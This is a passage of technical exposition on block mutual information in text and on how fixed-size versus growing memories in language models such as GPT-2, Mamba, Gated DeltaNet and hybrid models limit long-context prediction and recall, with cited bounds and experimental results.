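I(A;B) and I(A;B | G) can differ greatly in either direction. The opening chapters of a novel reveal the names of the main characters, which help to predict the final chapters. Someone who has read the middle already knows the names, so I(A;B | G) leaves them out. If instead A is a message, G contains a random key and B is the message encrypted with that key, then A and B share no information on their own, but they share the whole message given the key. Conditioning on a long stretch of adjacent text can therefore exclude much of the information shared at a distance, or lead to an overestimate of it.

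Measurements of adjacent blocks give an upper limit on the information shared by blocks A and B separated by a gap G, since B alone cannot reveal more about A than G and B together. For example, two blocks of 1,000 tokens separated by 2,000 tokens share no more than the first 1,000 tokens share with the remaining 3,000, which is about 2,000 bits according to the fitted curves. The true amount could be anywhere from zero to this limit. In the random pair model with an exponent of 0.8, two blocks separated by a gap as wide as each block share about 29% as much information as adjacent blocks of the same size, and this amount grows with block size at the same exponent. Whether text behaves similarly depends on how much of the shared information concerns whole documents and how much concerns the passage around the cut.

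A language model could be used to estimate I(A;B) by comparing the code length of B alone with its code length given A and a note that some text is missing. Ordinary models have had little training on text with large pieces removed, so they would probably use A poorly and underestimate I(A;B). Training a model on texts with gaps of many widths would reduce this error and make it possible to measure how the shared information between whole passages changes with distance.

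## Experiments with language models that have a fixed-size memory

A language model that reads a text once, from start to finish, can use earlier passages only through what it has stored about them. Its memory is therefore a summary of the past for predicting the future, and its designers choose the size of that summary. If a small summary of a long text were enough, a model with a small, fixed-size memory should predict the rest of the text as well as a model that keeps everything.

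### How much a memory of a given size can carry

Chen and colleagues call a model's stored record of the past its history state. It is the smallest set of internal variables that, together with the current token, determines the model's predictions for everything that follows. For a text of length L cut in the middle, they prove that

I_model(L) ≤ C × dim(z) + log M.

Here I_model(L) is the block mutual information between the two halves, computed from the model's own probabilities, dim(z) is the number of values in the history state at the cut, M is the size of the vocabulary, and C is a constant.

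The proof applies the cut bound to a model, with the history state and the current token as the Markov blanket between the two halves. The current token holds at most log M. If the computer stores each value in the state with 16 binary digits, the state holds at most 16 bits of information per value, so C is 16. Chen and colleagues also prove the bound for values with unlimited precision, provided a small change in the state changes the uncertainty of the predictions only slightly. Rounding the state then has little effect, as it did for the coin of unknown bias.

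The information shared between the two halves of a real text grows as L^β, where L is the length of the text and β has been measured at roughly 0.6 to 0.83. A series of models can match this growth at every length only if their states grow at least as fast as L^β. With β = 0.8, a text 1,000 times as long needs a state at least 250 times as large, if the state was already full at the shorter length. A large enough state doesn't guarantee a match, because it can still hold the wrong information.

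The same reasoning gives a lower bound on how much worse a model predicts when its memory is too small. Suppose the halves of a 4,000-token text share 2,000 bits, and the state and current token can together hold only 1,000 bits. The model then needs at least 1,000 more bits than a perfect predictor to encode the second half, or half a bit per token on average. The excess could be larger, and the bound does not show which tokens the model will predict badly.

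### Growing and fixed memories

Most language models are transformers. Each attention layer of a transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it reads. When the model predicts a later token, the layer compares a third list, called a query, with all the stored keys and retrieves mainly the values whose keys match. This memory grows in proportion to L, faster than L^β.

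State space models, such as Mamba and its successor Mamba2, replace this growing store with a state of fixed size. *SinkState* (2026) gives the rule that a typical layer uses to update its state H when it reads token t:

H_t = α_t H_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ.

The layer multiplies the old state by a number α_t between 0 and 1, which weakens everything already there, and then adds the outer product of the new value v_t and key k_t. Multiplying the state by a query retrieves a mixture of the stored values, weighted toward those whose keys resemble the query. *Priming* (2026) describes such a state as a fading memory, which loses information as the text gets longer.

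With a constant α of 0.99, a stored value halves every 69 tokens. This decay is exponential, while correlations in text decay more slowly. But a model has many such states and can use a different rate for each, so it can approximate a power law over a limited range, as a large regular grammar can. The model also computes α_t from the current token, so it can keep a value for longer by setting α_t close to one. Slow decay alone therefore doesn't make a fixed-size memory inadequate, but the growth of shared information eventually does, because changing the rates doesn't increase the state's capacity.

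In slides for a 2025 conference, Chen and colleagues concluded that neither transformers nor state space models are optimal, because a transformer's memory grows faster than their condition requires and a state space model's does not grow. They proposed looking for designs whose memory grows as L^β.

### GPT-2 and Mamba on long sequences

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 (a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019), Mamba and Mamba2 in several sizes. They began with artificial data, the three-copy family of Gaussian sequences, whose shared information grows as L^0.79. They combined 64 independent sequences by treating the 64 numbers at each position as one token, which brought the amount of shared information close to that of real text. The exact probabilities are known for these sequences, so the researchers could measure how far each model's predictions were from them.

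On sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba performed about as well as GPT-2. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-2's error was still about the same at every position, but the smaller Mamba and Mamba2 models did worse as the context grew. Only much larger versions came close to GPT-2.

They then trained GPT-2 and Mamba on 4,096-token passages from books published before 1919. The smallest GPT-2 and the smallest Mamba did equally well near the start of a passage, but GPT-2 did better later on. The next size up showed the same pattern. A Mamba model with 790 million parameters did better than a GPT-2 model with 355 million at early positions, but only equally well at late ones. Mamba therefore needed more than twice as many parameters to match GPT-2 at late positions.

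The table gives the average code length over all positions, converted to bits, and the number of values each model stores by the end of a passage, calculated from the standard designs.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Stored values after 4,096 tokens (millions) | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 125 | 75 | 4.29 |
| Mamba | 130 | 0.6 | 4.49 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 | 201 | 4.00 |
| Mamba | 370 | 1.6 | 4.15 |
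| Mamba | 790 | 2.4 | 3.99 |

At similar parameter counts, the fixed-size memory adds 0.15 to 0.19 bits per token, or about 4% of the code length. This is a modest increase for a memory more than a hundred times smaller. The largest Mamba model eliminates this difference on average, with about one eighty-fifth as many stored values as GPT-2 medium.

Chen and colleagues do not conclude that Mamba is an inferior design, because a larger Mamba model can still require less computation than a smaller transformer. Mamba's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while a transformer's grows with the square of the length.

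### Why a state can fail before it is full

The experiments agree with the direction of the theory, but none of the models was near the theorem's limit. The smallest Mamba model has about 590,000 values in its state. Chen and colleagues stored each value in 32 bits, so the state could in principle hold 19 million bits. The two halves of a 4,000-token text share only about 2,000 bits of information. If shared information kept growing with an exponent of 0.8, it would not fill the state until the text was several hundred million tokens long. The theorem therefore cannot explain why small Mamba models fell behind at 4,096 tokens.

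A more likely explanation is that the model cannot use most of this capacity. A layer retrieves a value cleanly only if its key is perpendicular to all the other keys, and keys with 128 numbers allow at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions. If the layer stores more values than that, they interfere with one another, even though the state has many unused bits.

A useful memory may also have to hold far more than the shared information, as in the erasure chain. Suppose a text contains 10,000 details of 20 bits each, and each detail has a 1% chance of mattering later. The details contribute about 2,000 bits of shared information, but a reader has to store all 200,000 bits to be ready for any of them. A transformer stores every detail automatically, while a model with a fixed-size memory has to learn which ones to drop.

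The comparison also changes more than the size of the state. From the 370-million-parameter to the 790-million-parameter Mamba model, the state grows by only half, while the number of parameters more than doubles. The larger model may do better because its state is larger, or because it has learned more about English and relies less on the context.

### Changing the size of the state

Later experiments changed the state but left most of the model alone. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, removed parts of the state from trained models, then briefly retrained the models. They report perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely options.

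For Gated DeltaNet, a fixed-state model with 1.3 billion parameters, their main method gave these perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Share of the state removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 30% | 15.9 |
| 50% | 16.3 |
| 75% | 17.9 |

The original model scored 16.8, so the model with half its state did slightly better, presumably because of the extra training. On a second test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, its perplexity rose from 9.7 to 12.0. Nazari and Rusch also found that a few strong patterns dominate the states of trained models, which suggests the models leave much of their memory unused when predicting ordinary text.

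Halving the state left a summary that was nearly as good for predicting Wikipedia but clearly worse for answering questions about details. On RULER, a set of tests that includes finding particular facts in a long text, the score fell from 38.8 to 27.5 with texts of about 4,000 tokens. On the part that hides a single fact in unrelated text, the score fell from 81.3 to 61.9.

The two kinds of task differ in how much a summary can leave out. In ordinary text, few tokens depend on an exact detail from thousands of tokens earlier, so errors on those tokens hardly affect the average. In a recall test, every answer depends on such a detail. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, analyses an extreme version in which a model reads n random pairs of symbols and must then give the partner of any symbol it is asked about. A symbol from a vocabulary of size V carries log₂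 V bits, and no part of the list helps to predict another. For a state of S bits and an error rate of ε, Zhou proves that

n ≤ S / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1).

A model with a fixed-size state can therefore recall at most a fixed number of pairs, however long the text. Like the bound of Chen and colleagues, this limit can be far above what models achieve. In Zhou's example of a small model with 32 symbols, the limit is 18,724 pairs, but the test can include at most 32 because each pair must start with a different symbol.

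Other work suggests that prediction improves gradually as the state gets larger. In *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026), performance on a collection of simple short stories improved smoothly as the size of the model's memory increased. *M²RNN* (2026) reports that larger states also improve predictions when the number of parameters stays the same.

*M²RNN* also shows that a model with a fixed memory can predict text at least as well as a transformer at 4,096 tokens. The paper compares models with 7 billion parameters, about 1.1 billion of them active for each token, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. On Wikipedia text, the transformer's perplexity was 14.9 and Mamba2's was 13.7, the reverse of the order that Chen and colleagues found for GPT-2 and Mamba on books. The two studies used different models, texts and amounts of training, so the disadvantage of a fixed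 memory at this length is evidently small enough for other design choices to outweigh it. Perplexity averaged over positions can still hide a disadvantage at late positions, which is where Chen and colleagues found it.

### Combining the two kinds of memory

Many recent language models are hybrids, with many fixed-state layers and a few attention layers that keep every token. In the *M²RNN* comparison, a hybrid with one attention layer in every eight reached a perplexity of 13.1, better than either the transformer or Mamba2 alone. Zhou points out that such a hybrid's memory still grows in proportion to the text's length, although much more slowly than a transformer's. It therefore meets the L^β condition, while a hybrid whose attention layers attend to only a fixed number of recent tokens does not.

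Nazari and Rusch also halved the fixed states in Qwen3.5 9B, a hybrid model. Its RULER score barely changed, from 93.9 to 93.6. They suggest that the attention layers preserve the exact details, so the fixed states can be small. The comparison with Gated DeltaNet is only suggestive, because the hybrid is also about seven times as large and scored much higher before its states were halved.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Olmo Hybrid*, using two models with about 7 billion parameters. Both have full attention in a quarter of their layers. In the other layers, the original model, Olmo 3, keeps an exact record of only the last 4,096 tokens, while the hybrid keeps a fixed-size summary of the whole text so far. Merrill and colleagues put the memory per layer at 16 MiB for a typical exact record and 1.05 MiB for the summary. A full-attention layer needs up to 512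 MiB for a text of 32,000 tokens.

The hybrid reached the same prediction error on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer training tokens. When both models used the same method to adapt to long texts, the hybrid scored 92.8 on RULER at 4,000 tokens, against 95.8 for Olmo 3, but at 64,000 tokens it scored 76.9 against 70.9. In these layers, a small summary of everything was more useful for long texts than a larger, exact record of the recent past. Memory may not fully explain the hybrid's advantage, because Merrill and colleagues also show that the hybrid can do some step-by-step computations that neither kind of layer can do alone.
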